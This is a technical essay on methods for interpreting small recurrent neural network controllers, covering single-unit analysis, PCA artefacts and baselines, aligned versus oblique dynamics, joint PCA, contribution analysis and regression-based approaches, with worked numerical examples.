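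Studying each cell in isolation is a likely source of error. In the intact network, a cell's gates respond to the other 127 cells as well as to the input, so a cell that responds strongly alone may stay shut. A cell with a large response may also feed into cells that don't respond to it. None of the four tasks involves control, so the ablation results don't show whether the method would find the cells that matter when a controller's output changes its own input.

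The researchers also varied the size of the networks from 32 to 320 cells and retrained each one from scratch. The cells' response amplitude fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of cells, so a cell in the largest network responded about a tenth as strongly as a cell in the smallest. They conclude that each cell contributes less as the network grows. If so, studying a single cell is more useful in a small network, where silencing it should have a visible effect.

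Settling time stayed about the same at every network size for three of the four tasks, which suggests that the data determined the cells' speed. In the protein network, settling time fell sharply as size increased, which the researchers attribute to severe overfitting.

### Several variables in one unit, and one variable in several units

All of these methods assume that a single unit is a sensible thing to interpret. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) tests this assumption in controllers with ten hidden nodes. Each controller steers a simulated agent left or right to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has four sensors with a blind spot between them, so it must remember what it has seen. The researchers evolved plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and Markov Brains (networks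 of logic gates), and analysed the ones that played perfectly.

One study measured how many bits of information each node held about the block's size, direction and location beyond what the sensors showed at that moment. It then scored the overlap among these three amounts by adding the smaller value from each pair. For example, a node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A node with information about only one feature scores zero. A second score applies the same sum across nodes and is high when several nodes share the same information.

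Both scores were highest in the plain recurrent networks, lower in the LSTMs and lowest in the Markov Brains. Ten nodes were enough to give each of the three properties its own node, but the recurrent networks did not evolve that way. The scores rise with total information as well as with mixing, and networks trained by gradient descent might differ from evolved ones. Even so, the result shows that a very small network can be difficult to interpret unit by unit.

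In a larger network, some units' activity depended on both position and reward location. *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes an LSTM that learned to find rewards in a maze. The study reports that 163 of the 380 units were active at the start of the maze, and that 59.5% of these became active there only when the reward was on a particular return arm. An analyst who plotted such a unit against position alone would see it switch on at the start in some runs and not in others, for no apparent reason.

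Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, measured how far single neurons account for behaviours in controllers for a pendulum, a running robot and a simulated car. They fitted a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the robot's state, and treated each path through the tree as a behaviour. For each behaviour, they compared the two neurons that carry the most information about it. The mutual information gap is the difference between these two amounts of information, as a share of the behaviour's total uncertainty and corrected for overlap between behaviours. It is close to 1 if a single neuron accounts for the behaviour and close to 0 if the two neurons carry about the same amount of information.

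In the driving task, the gap was 0.39 for the NCP and between 0.14 and 0.20 for five other designs with similar numbers of cells, including an LSTM. In the running task, it was 0.22 for the NCP and between 0.15 and 0.19 for the rest. The NCP did best, but even there a behaviour was far from exclusive to its leading neuron. The comparison also uses only the NCP's command neurons but the full recurrent state of the other recurrent networks. Hasani and Rus worked on both this study and the original NCP.

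Wang and colleagues also computed a modularity score, which is meant to detect neurons that respond to several behaviours. All the networks scored above 0.95 out of 1 in the running and driving tasks. These high scores are weak evidence that each neuron has a single role, because the formula averages over every behaviour in the task. With 51 behaviours, a neuron that carries equal information about two of them and none about the others scores 0.98.

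Single neurons could still be informative. In the running robot, one command neuron followed the phases of the gait, and another peaked when a foot touched down too early or the robot began to flip forward. A neuron like the second could serve as a warning signal even if other neurons carry the same information.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect mixing. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fanthomme and Monasson (2020) trained recurrent networks to keep running totals of several input signals at once, with older inputs gradually fading. The output for each total was a weighted sum of all the hidden units. They found that when there are many more units than totals, the hidden state stays close to a D-dimensional surface, where D is the number of totals, and each unit carries some information about every total. A weighted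 sum can recover each total from mixed units, so training for correct outputs does not favor giving each total its own unit.

A driving controller could use the same arrangement with two units. Let u be the steering command and v an unrelated variable of equal variance, such as the brightness of the road. If h₁ = u + v and h₂ = u − v, each unit has a correlation of 0.71 with the steering command, and plotting either one against it gives widely scattered points. An analyst who reads both units together can recover the command exactly as (h₁ + h₂)/2.

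## Principal component analysis of the hidden units alone

PCA can recover a signal that no single unit shows clearly, but only if the signal varies enough. In the example of h₁ = u + v and h₂ = u − v, if the steering command u has a variance of 4 and the brightness v a variance of 1, the first component weights both units equally. Its score is proportional to h₁ + h₂, so it follows the steering exactly, and it explains 80% of the variance. If the variances are swapped, the first component still explains 80%, but its score follows the brightness, and the second component follows the steering. If the variances are equal, the two eigenvalues are equal and PCA cannot single out any direction.

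The eigenvalues from hidden-only PCA show roughly how many directions the hidden activity uses. An analyst can then check whether the score along one of these directions tracks the output. A match is informative because hidden-only PCA finds the direction without using the output, unlike methods that include the output in the analysis. This reasoning may not apply to a network like the lane-keeping NCP, where one of the recorded neurons may be the output.

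### The participation ratio

The participation ratio turns the list of eigenvalues into a single count of directions:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

It equals 1 if one component holds all the variance, and N if all N components hold the same amount. The two spectra below start with the shares that Hasani reported for the NCP (92%) and the LSTM (51%). The other values are made up.

- For 92, 5, 2 and 1, the ratio is 10,000/8,494, or about 1.2.
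- For 51, 25, 14 and 10, it is 10,000/3,522, or about 2.8.

The made-up values hardly change the ratio for the first spectrum, because any spectrum whose first component explains 92% of the variance has a ratio of about 1.2. They matter more for the second spectrum, the LSTM's, where at most three components are needed to reach 90% of the variance and the ratio is somewhere between 2.0 and 3.0.

Many researchers instead count the components needed to reach a threshold, such as 90% of the variance. The first spectrum needs one component and the second needs three. The participation ratio needs no threshold, but it almost ignores small components because it squares the eigenvalues. Dropping the last component from the first spectrum changes the ratio by only 2%, so the ratio would not reveal whether the steering command came from that component.

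Neither count describes the shape of the activity. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three datasets with identical principal components: a single cloud of points, a set of separate clusters and the outline of a dinosaur. Two controllers with the same eigenvalues could differ just as much in the shape of their activity.

### Other causes of a large first component

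As in the earlier examples, the first component's share of the variance can be large simply because one unit has a larger scale than the others or the network has few units.

A simple task has a similar effect. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to produce between one and five sine waves at once. The activity spread over more dimensions as the number of waves increased, and also when the researchers added inputs but kept the number of outputs fixed. Lane keeping at constant speed has one output, and the main thing that changes along the route is the road's curvature. A controller that uses one direction on such a route might use several on a road with junctions and other cars.

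Slow signals also inflate the first share, even when the units have nothing to do with one another. Let each unit drift at random by adding a small independent step at every moment. With many such units, component k explains on average

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance in a recording. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The participation ratio is 2.5, and it stays there however many more units the network has. Over a limited time, most drifting curves mainly move from one level to another, so many of them look related.

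Independent drift could therefore produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance, as in the CT-RNN, but is unlikely to produce one that explains 92%. Such drift is also an extreme case, because the leak in a continuous-time unit limits it. A unit with a time constant of 1 second doesn't drift far during several minutes of driving. Drift affects the first component's share most in recordings that last only a few time constants.

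### Oscillations that are not in the network

The principal components of drifting data can look like meaningful oscillations even though nothing in the network oscillates. Over the recording, the first component's score traces half a cosine wave, the second's a full wave, and the third's one and a half. Shinn described such artefacts in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In their commentary on that article, Dyer and Kording explain that oscillating components arise when PCA is applied to signals that are smooth in time or space, including shifted copies of a brief signal.

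PCA produces waves in time even though it ignores the order of the rows, because the scores are also the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, a matrix with one row and one column per time step. Each entry measures how similar the hidden state was at two moments. In smooth data, the similarity is high for neighbouring moments and falls as the gap grows. If the similarity depends only on the gap, and the end of the recording joins up with its beginning, the eigenvectors are exactly sine and cosine waves. Each eigenvalue is then the strength of one frequency in the data. Slow waves come first because smooth data contain mostly low frequencies. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the analogous result for physical systems on a regular grid, where the components correspond to waves and the eigenvalues to a Fourier transform of the data.

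In an example that takes only a few lines of code, Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random levels, held each for five steps, and made 1,000 copies of the resulting staircase, each shifted by a random amount. PCA on the copies returned sine waves.

Hidden units that respond to the same bend with different delays are also shifted copies of one signal. Plotting the first score against the second may then give an arc or a loop, which is easy to mistake for a repeating cycle in the network's dynamics. To establish a real cycle, an analyst must show that the hidden state returns to where it was and that the network restores the cycle after a disturbance. *The purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post about how activity changes from layer to layer in a transformer, similarly warns that an analyst who finds activity resembling a random walk has not found a pattern in the processing.

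### Baselines

Several comparisons can show whether a low dimension or a match with the output means anything.

Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, warn economists that a few factors can seem to account for most of the drift in a dataset. They advise always comparing an analysis of the levels with an analysis of the step-to-step changes. For a controller, this means running PCA a second time on h(t) − h(t−1). With 64 independently drifting units and one minute of data at 30 steps a second, the first component's share of the variance falls from about 61% to about 2%. If a common signal drives the units, their changes also move together and the share stays higher. However, taking differences amplifies fast noise, so a low share for the changes does not rule out a slow common signal.

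Krause and colleagues found that fewer than ten dimensions captured over 95% of the variance in their 100-unit networks throughout training, and that the activity was already low-dimensional before training began. Low dimensionality therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a compact solution. To compare a trained driving controller with an untrained one, the analyst can keep the trained image filters, reset the recurrent weights to their random starting values, and replay the same frames. Replay is necessary because the untrained controller would leave the road.

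To compare a 64-unit network with a 19-unit one, an analyst can standardise all units, draw many random sets of 19 from the larger network, and run PCA on each set. This removes the smaller network's advantage of having fewer units to summarise, but 19 cells sampled from a larger LSTM are not equivalent to an LSTM trained with 19 cells.

**Time-shifted data.** A circular shift moves a recording forward by some number of steps and puts the rows that fall off the end back at the beginning. What it tests depends on whether all units move together:

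- If the analyst shifts every unit by a different amount, each curve stays as smooth as before but the coordination between units is lost. A first component that explains much more variance in the real data than in the shifted data reflects coordination.
- If all units move by the same amount while the output stays in place, the components and eigenvalues do not change at all. Only the match in time between hidden activity and output is lost, so this version tests whether a component tracks the output.

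*Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, a study of mice making choices, uses the common shift. The researchers tested whether they could decode how far a trial had progressed from neural activity, and repeated the decoding on 500 shifted versions of each mouse's data. If k of these versions do at least as well as the real data, the p-value is (k + 1)/501, so the smallest possible value is about 0.002. *Risk reshapes amygdala representation of choice* uses only 100 rotated datasets for its comparison but reports a significance threshold of 0.001. The same counting rule could not give a p-value below 1/101, or about 0.01, so that threshold must depend on some further assumption.

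Shuffling each unit's time steps at random would be too weak a baseline, because it destroys the smoothness along with the coordination. The same problem affects parallel analysis, a method for choosing the number of components, which is covered in a data science course by the University of Michigan's SOCR. In its usual form, it keeps components whose eigenvalues exceed those of random data of the same size. If the random data have no smoothness, slow but unrelated units will produce components that pass this test. When a car drives several laps of the same loop, circularly shifting a unit's activity by a whole lap nearly restores its original match with the other units, so the analyst should leave out such shifts.

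### Large components and the readout

A first component can pass the first three of these tests and the coordination test while having little to do with the output. In the NCP, the first component leaves 8% of the variance unexplained, which is more than the roughly 5% that the motor neuron would account for if all 19 neurons varied equally. The first component could therefore explain 92% of the variance and still contain no steering signal, although Hasani's maps of the route suggest that it does contain one.

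Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, worked out when this separation occurs. In their notation, the output z is the product of two vectors, the readout weights w and the hidden state x. Any such product equals the length of the first vector times the length of the second times the cosine of the angle between them. If ρ stands for the cosine, then

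z = ρ × |w| × |x|

where |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and |x| is the same quantity for the activities. The researchers call ρ the correlation between the readout and the hidden state. When it is large, the dynamics are aligned: the biggest movements of the hidden state point along the readout and produce the output. When it is small, the dynamics are oblique, and the output comes from small components while the largest ones run nearly at right angles to the readout.

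The task fixes how large z has to be, so if the readout weights are large, either the hidden state or ρ must be small. A recurrent network sustains its activity by feeding it back to itself, and noise would soon disrupt weak activity. The network therefore cannot easily keep its hidden state small, so ρ must be small instead.

With 256 units whose activities are around 1, |x| is about 16. Schuessler and colleagues count a readout as small if |w| is about 1/√N, which here is 1/16, and as large if |w| is about 1. To produce an output of 1, ρ must be close to 1 with a small readout but only about 1/16 with a large one. A ρ of 1/16 corresponds to an angle of 86 degrees between the readout and the hidden state.

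This argument depends on noise during training. Networks with large readouts that were trained without noise to produce a sine wave reached two other solutions. Networks whose activity initially died out learned a very faint oscillation, which noise later destroyed. Networks that started out chaotic stayed chaotic, and training adjusted them just enough to produce the sine wave during the training interval but not after it. Training with noise eliminated both solutions and led to oblique dynamics.

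Large readout weights also amplify any noise that lies along the readout. In the researchers' analysis, the network first learns to produce the right output on average. In a second, much slower phase, it develops a negative feedback loop that damps fluctuations along the readout but hardly affects the large components. In the oblique networks, the hidden state ended up fluctuating less along the readout than in a random direction.

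### The cycling task

The clearest demonstration uses a task modelled on an experiment in which monkeys turned a hand pedal. A short pulse sets the direction, and the network's two outputs must then trace a circle clockwise or anticlockwise. Schuessler and colleagues trained only the recurrent weights of two 256-unit networks, one with small readout weights and one with large ones, and both learned the task.

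| | Aligned network | Oblique network |
|---|---|---|
| Readout weights | Small | Large |
| Components that explain 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |
| R² of the output reconstructed from two components | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Components needed for an R² above 0.9 | 2 | 8 |

The two networks look almost the same by variance alone, but the first two components contain practically the whole output in the aligned network and almost none of it in the oblique one. In the oblique network, even the five components that cover 90% of the variance are not enough to reconstruct the output well.

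In the aligned network, the hidden state rotates in opposite directions for clockwise and anticlockwise outputs. In the oblique network, the first two components rotate in the same direction for both outputs, and the opposite rotations appear only in components with little variance. An analyst who plotted the first two components would see two clean circles and could easily mistake them for the output. The monkeys' motor cortex had shown the same pattern, with the largest components rotating in the same direction regardless of the direction of the muscle activity.

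The large components of an oblique network still affect its later behavior. The researchers pushed the hidden state of each network once, either along a large component or along the readout. A push along a large component permanently shifted the timing of the output in both networks. A push along the readout had a lasting effect only in the aligned network. In the oblique network, the output, which normally stays between −1 and 1, jumped to about 80 and then returned to its normal course. The largest components seem to act as a clock that keeps the movement going, while smaller ones turn it into the right output.

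### How common oblique dynamics are

Schuessler and colleagues repeated the comparison on five neuroscience tasks, including ones that require memory or a decision, with five networks of 512 units per condition. Training now adjusted all the weights. On every task, large initial readouts led to oblique dynamics and small ones to aligned dynamics. Training could have changed the size of the readouts, but the gap between large and small ones remained. They also note that standard software starts with large readout weights by default. An engineer who keeps this default may therefore get an oblique controller.

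Oblique networks also differed more from one another. Three aligned networks trained on the cycling task had nearly the same trajectories apart from a rotation, while the trajectories of three oblique ones were visibly different. The output puts few constraints on the large components of an oblique network, so chance differences in training can shape them. A PCA plot of one oblique network may therefore reveal little about another trained on the same task.

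Real brains lie between the two extremes. The researchers usually had to estimate the readout by fitting the activity of recorded neurons to the animal's movements. ρ was 0.04 to 0.07 for the monkeys that turned a pedal and 0.13 for two other movement tasks. It was highest, at 0.17 to 0.23, when monkeys moved a cursor with their brain activity. In those experiments, the experimenters chose the readout themselves and usually placed it among the largest components. The differences are smaller than in the simulations, and the recordings also differ in their number of neurons, which affects ρ.

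A given correlation is weaker evidence of alignment in a small controller than in a large one, because two random directions in N dimensions have a typical correlation of 1/√N. This is 0.04 for 512 units, 0.13 for 64 and 0.23 for 19, so a ρ of 0.2 would be strong evidence of alignment with 512 units but no better than chance with 19. Large and small readouts also differ by a factor of √N, which is 23 with 512 units and only about 4 with 19, so the two regimes should be harder to tell apart in a small network. Schuessler and colleagues did not test networks that small, and none of their networks received feedback from the effects of its own output, as a driving controller does.

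### Operative dimensions

A network's recurrent weights show a related mismatch between variance and function. These weights form a matrix W with one row and one column per unit. As in a table of activity, some directions in W account for more of its variance than others. Krause and colleagues asked how many of these directions a network needs.

In one study, researchers trained 100-unit networks on two tasks. In the first, a cue indicated which of two noisy signals the network had to add up over time and which it had to ignore. In the second, the network had to generate a sine wave at a given frequency. They then rebuilt the recurrent weight matrix W from its largest directions, adding them one at a time. In the example network for the first task, they needed 88 of the 100 directions to restore the original performance, which they defined as an error of no more than four times that of the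 full network. Performance did not improve steadily as they added directions. In one case, a network rebuilt from 60 directions chose correctly, but adding the 61st made it choose incorrectly.

The researchers therefore ranked directions by their effect on the next state. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose about 120 hidden states, evenly spaced along the paths that the network typically follows during the task.
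2. At each state, remove one direction a from the weights, which gives Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW), and measure how far the next hidden state moves from where it would have been.
3. Find the direction whose removal moves the next state the most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Combine the directions from all the chosen states, giving more weight to those with larger effects.

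The resulting directions are the operative dimensions. For the first task, 15 of them were enough to restore the original performance, compared with 88 of the high-variance directions. For the sine wave, 29 were enough, compared with 86. These figures refer to directions in the units' outgoing connections. An analogous analysis of incoming connections gave 27 for the first task and 41 for the sine wave.

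"High-variance" refers here to the weights, so the gap between 15 and 88 does not measure how poorly PCA on the hidden units would perform. But networks rebuilt from the largest principal components of the activity also needed more directions than networks rebuilt from operative dimensions, so a direction's share of the activity variance was an imperfect guide to how much the network depended on it.

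The method preserves the network's behaviour only near the states that the analyst chose. When the researchers picked random states instead, the resulting directions worked much less well. For a driving controller, directions found on a dry road might miss others that matter in the rain. The method is also designed to preserve the whole path of the hidden state, including parts that don't affect the output, so it doesn't identify which directions produce the steering command.

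### Variance explained and output reconstruction

These results suggest a simple check for any hidden-only PCA. For each number of components k, the analyst should report both how much variance the first k components explain and how well they reconstruct the output.

Schuessler and colleagues computed the second figure by projecting the hidden activity onto the first k components and predicting the output from these scores with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. For a driving controller, it makes sense to fit the regression on some stretches of road and compute R² on others, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a random split would put near-duplicates in both sets.

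Only the start of the reconstruction curve is informative, because all N components together reconstruct the output perfectly in any network whose readout is a weighted sum of the recorded units. The start shows whether the reconstruction improves as quickly as the variance explained with each added component. In the cycling task, reconstructing the output took half as many components as explaining 90% of the variance in the aligned network, and 1.6 times as many in the oblique one.

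In a lane-keeping network, the first component might explain 92% of the variance in hidden activity and also predict the steering with an R² of 0.95. If the R² were only 0.05, the component would mostly reflect something else, such as changes in the light, and the analyst would have to look for the steering in the smaller components.

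## Principal component analysis with the output included

Hidden-only PCA can miss the output when the output depends on small components. A simple remedy, called joint PCA, is to add the output to the table of hidden activity as another column and run PCA on the whole table. The 2020 lane-keeping study used this method for one of its displays. In joint PCA, the output helps determine the components, but its influence depends on its units of measurement and the number of hidden units, both of which are unrelated to how closely the hidden activity follows the output.

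### The enlarged covariance matrix

Let C be the covariance matrix of the N hidden units, c the list of covariances between each unit and the output, and σ² the variance of the output. The analyst multiplies the output by a factor a before appending it. The enlarged covariance matrix has N + 1 rows and columns, in four blocks:

| | Hidden units | Scaled output |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden units** | C | a·c |
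| **Scaled output** | a·cᵀ | a²·σ² |

The factor a stands for any choice of scale. For example, a = 57.3 converts a steering angle from radians to degrees, and a = 1/σ standardises the output.

With a linear readout y = w·h, the new blocks contain nothing that C and w do not already determine, because c = C·w and σ² = w·C·w. Appending the output then amounts to stretching the hidden space, as four steps show:

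1. The last column of the joint table is a·X·w, where X is the centred table of hidden activity. The whole table is therefore Z = X·[I, a·w], where I is the identity matrix.
2. The scores of hidden-only PCA are the scaled eigenvectors of XXᵀ. For the joint table, the corresponding matrix is ZZᵀ = X·(I + a²·w·wᵀ)·Xᵀ.
3. The matrix in brackets multiplies w by 1 + a²|w|² and leaves every direction at right angles to w unchanged. Its square root, S, therefore stretches space along w by √(1 + a²|w|²) and does nothing else.
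4. Since ZZᵀ = (X·S)·(X·S)ᵀ, ordinary PCA on the stretched activity X·S gives the same scores and the same nonzero eigenvalues as joint PCA.

Joint PCA adds no information about a controller with a linear readout. It increases the variance along the readout by a factor of 1 + a²|w|², which can change the components and their order.

Joint PCA is closely related to principal covariates regression, a statistical method explained in *Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression* (Helfrecht, Cersonsky and colleagues, 2020). Principal covariates regression finds a few directions that both reconstruct the original variables and predict an outcome, with weight α on reconstruction and 1 − α on prediction. The solution comes from the matrix α·XXᵀ + (1 − α)·ŷŷᵀ, where ŷ is the linear prediction of the output from the hidden units. With a linear readout and an exact fit, ŷ equals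 y, and the method gives the same components as joint PCA with a² = (1 − α)/α.

Joint PCA and principal covariates regression differ when the readout is nonlinear. Joint PCA also uses the part of the output that no weighted sum of hidden units can reproduce, while principal covariates regression drops it. The scores from principal covariates regression therefore depend only on the hidden activity, so an analyst can compute them for a new recording without knowing the output.

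### A worked example

Suppose a network has two independent hidden units, h₁ with a variance of 9 and h₂ with a variance of 1. The output is y = 2h₂, so the readout is w = (0, 2) and h₁ has no effect on the output. Appending the output raises the variance along h₂ from 1 to 1 + 4a² and leaves the variance along h₁ at 9.

| Output in the data | Variance along h₁ | Variance along the output direction | First component |
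|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 9 | 1 | h₁, with 9/10 or 90% |
| Included, a = 1 | 9 | 5 | h₁, with 9/14 or 64% |
| Included, a = 2 | 9 | 17 | Output direction, with 17/26 or 65% |
| Included, a = 57.3 | 9 | About 13,100 | Output direction, with 99.9% |

The order flips once a exceeds √2 (about 1.41). Rescaling the output by a factor of 2 or converting it from radians to degrees is therefore enough to flip the order, even though the controller and its activity are the same in every row.

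Including the output can affect the ranking of components even after standardising. If h₁, h₂ and y all have a variance of 1, the output direction explains 2/3 of the total variance and ranks first. Without the output, the two standardised units explain 50% each, so the appended column alone determines the ranking in this case.

### Large scale factors and partial least squares

As a grows, the score of the first component approaches a rescaled copy of the output. Its weights on the hidden units behave differently. Let u be the hidden part of the first component, s its weight on the scaled output and λ its eigenvalue. The first N rows of the eigenvector equation are

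C·u + a·s·c = λ·u

When a is large, λ is close to a²σ² and s is close to 1. C·u is then negligible next to λ·u, so u ≈ c/(a·σ²). As a grows, the hidden part u shrinks and its direction approaches that of c, the covariance of the hidden units with the output.

This is also the first direction of partial least squares, which *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) defines as a method that finds weighted sums of two sets of variables with the largest possible covariance. With a single output, the covariance between u·h and y is u·c, which, for u of length 1, is largest when u points along c.

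The directions c and w coincide in the worked example but not in general, because c = C·w also depends on how the hidden units vary together. Suppose h₁ and h₂ now have a covariance of 1.5 (a correlation of 0.5) and the output is still 2h₂. Then c = (3, 2). The table gives each method's weights for the two units, scaled to length 1.

| Method | Weight on h₁ | Weight on h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-only PCA | 0.98 | 0.18 |
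| Joint PCA, a = 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Joint PCA, a = 2 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Partial least squares | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Linear regression | 0 | 1 |

Even in the limit, joint PCA weights h₁ more heavily than h₂, although h₁ has no direct effect on the output. A large PCA weight on a hidden unit is therefore no evidence that the unit drives the output.

A large value of a also hides structure unrelated to the output. Helfrecht and colleagues mapped 25,600 atomic environments in organic crystals and predicted a magnetic property of each nucleus. When they put all the weight on prediction, the map was as accurate as plain regression but lost the structure of the dataset, and its second direction held no useful information. The environments separated clearly by chemical element when all the weight was on reconstruction. A joint PCA plot of a driving controller with a heavily scaled output would likewise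 sort the points by steering along its first axis, whatever else the hidden units encoded.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

Standardising every column makes the total variance equal the number of columns. The output then contributes 1/14 (7.1%) of the total variance in a network with 13 recorded cells, and 1/65 (1.5%) in a network with 64.

This can make a small network look more closely tied to its output. Consider an output that has nothing to do with the hidden activity. In joint PCA, it forms a component of its own with an eigenvalue of 1, and the score of that component is the output itself. Its rank depends on the other eigenvalues:

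- Suppose that the largest hidden component of the 13 cells explains 92% of their variance. Its eigenvalue is 11.96, and the other twelve share the remaining 1.04. Unless one of them takes almost all of that, the output ranks second.
- Suppose that four components of the 64 cells explain 51, 25, 14 and 10% of their variance. Their eigenvalues are 32.6, 16, 9 and 6.4, so the output ranks fifth.

A plot of the first two components would separate left turns from right turns perfectly in the small network and not at all in the large one, even though the cells carry no information about steering in either network.

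The effect on variance explained is smaller. If the first hidden component explains 50% of the variance in both networks and follows the output exactly, appending the output raises that component's share to 53.6% in the network with 13 cells and to 50.8% in the one with 64. This bias is too small to produce a large gap in variance explained between two such networks, but it can change which variable appears on the axes of a plot.

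An analyst can equalise the output's share across networks by choosing a different scale for each. In the 64-cell network, a = 2.2 gives the standardised output the same 1/14 of the total as in the 13-cell network. *Principal Covariate Regression with Nuclear Norm Penalty* (Liu, Verbeij and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule. It divides the predictors and the outcomes each by the overall size of their block before applying the weights α and 1 − α, so the number of predictors no longer affects the balance. With α = 0.5, the output counts as much as all the hidden units together. Equal shares make two joint analyses more comparable, but each still includes the output.

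### Descriptive and circular uses

Joint PCA is a reasonable way to see which units vary with the output. Given 64 activity curves, one can use the component with a large weight on the output to see which units rise on left turns, which fall and which contribute little to it. This gives a list of units to examine more closely or silence later.

The argument becomes circular if the analyst then cites the correlation between that component and the output as a discovery. The score of a joint component is

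z(t) = u·h(t) + s·a·y(t)

so the output appears on both sides of the comparison. In the example of the unrelated output, the correlation is exactly 1 and the hidden units contribute nothing to it.

A time-shift test shows how much of the correlation between a joint component and the output arises because the output was included in the PCA. The analyst shifts the output in time relative to the hidden activity, reruns the joint PCA, and correlates the new component with the shifted output. Rerunning the PCA is essential because shifting the output changes the joint components, unlike components computed from hidden activity alone. If the correlation is about as high as before the shift, the original correlation is not evidence that the hidden activity tracks the output.

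PCA on all 19 neurons of the lane-keeping network carries the same risk, because it is joint PCA with the output at whatever scale the motor neuron has.

Even with the output left out of the PCA, predicting it from all the hidden units is trivial when the readout is linear. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) includes a stricter test, which measures what activity predicts after projecting it into the readout's null space, the set of directions that do not affect the current output. For one output, the projection is

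h_null = h − w·(w·h)/|w|²

If h_null still predicts the steering on new roads, the network carries information related to the steering outside the direction that produces it. In the worked example with independent units, only h₁ remains after the projection, and it does not predict the steering. The same work also plots activity along two hidden principal components and a separate output axis, which shows the output next to the hidden activity without using it to compute the components.

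### Principal components of contributions

An analyst who knows the readout weights can use them instead of appending the output. Unit i contributes w_i·h_i(t) directly to the output, and these contributions sum to the output, apart from a constant. PCA on the contributions gives little influence to a very active unit with a tiny weight, or to a unit with a large weight whose activity barely changes.

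Sanger introduced contribution analysis in 1989 and applied it to a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech. He multiplied each contribution by the sign of the correct answer, so that a positive value meant the contribution pushed the output toward its target. *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* (Shultz and Elman, 1994) extended the method to networks in which inputs and early hidden units connect directly to the output. PCA on hidden activity alone would miss those direct connections.

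Standardising the contributions defeats the purpose of the method, because dividing w_i·h_i by its standard deviation cancels the weight's magnitude and leaves only the unit's standardised activity, with its sign reversed if the weight is negative. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane therefore ran PCA on the covariance matrix of the contributions instead of the correlation matrix in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*. They also dropped Sanger's multiplication by the target's sign.

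They tested the change on three problems. In one, a network had to classify points in a square, with diagonally opposite quadrants in the same class. With the covariance matrix, the first component separated the two classes and explained 44.3% of the variance, while the next two followed the horizontal and vertical position of the point. With the correlation matrix, the class appeared only in the third component.

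In a harder problem, the network had to tell apart two interlocking spirals of 97 points each. None of the earlier analyses had shown a clear separation, but principal component analysis using the covariance matrix did. The second and fourth components, which explained 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance, together separated the spirals with 11 points from each misplaced. The largest component explained 40.7% and followed one of the input coordinates.

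The spiral result shows that the largest component of the contributions need not be the output. This can happen when contributions cancel. Suppose two units have readout weights of 1 and activities of 10u + v and −10u + v, where u and v are unrelated signals of equal variance. The output is 2v because u cancels in the sum, but the first component of the contributions follows u and explains 99% of their variance.

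Contribution analysis is most useful when the readout is linear and the analyst wants to know which units produce the current output. In a recurrent controller, it does not capture the influence that units have on the output through other units. The 12 interneurons of the lane-keeping network have no direct connection to the motor neuron, so their direct contributions are zero, no matter how much the steering depends on them.

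### Methods that look for output-related directions

Partial least squares suits recordings with many correlated units and few independent movements, where ordinary regression weights become unstable. *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (2025) compares it with regression on principal components in 500 simulated datasets, giving both methods the correct number of directions, five. Regression on principal components still had a very large bias because some irrelevant features varied a lot. The same situation arises in the worked example, where h₁ dominates the first component.

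Reduced-rank regression is designed for several outputs, such as the joint torques of a simulated body. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) describes it as ordinary regression followed by PCA on the predicted outputs. The method keeps the few patterns that account for most of the predictable variation in the outputs. With a single steering command, there is only one pattern to keep, so the method gives the same answer as ordinary regression.

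The number of dimensions depends on how the analyst fits the model. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of a monkey's brain from 111 neurons in another. On held-out data, the standard method did best with four dimensions, while a version that penalises large weights kept improving up to seven. An analyst who reports that a robot's torques depend on four hidden dimensions should also state the penalty used.

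Wu and Pillow also propose an index of how well a mapping lines up with the largest components of its input. For a single linear output, it reduces to

(σ²/|w|² − λ_min) / (λ_max − λ_min)

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of C. The index is 1 when the readout points along the largest component and 0 when it points along the smallest. In the worked example with independent units, it is (4/4 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0. Unlike a joint PCA plot, the index does not depend on the scale of the output, because changing the scale changes σ² and |w|² by the same factor.

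For variables other than the output, researchers often use targeted dimensionality reduction, which finds an axis in hidden space for each variable by regression. In a driving controller, the variables might be the curvature of the road and the car's distance from the centre of the lane. The regression adds information because the readout weights do not give these axes.

Finding such an axis doesn't show that the network relies on it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained ten recurrent networks of 256 units to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. The regression axes predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals with an R² of about 0.77, but removing either axis from the hidden state at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

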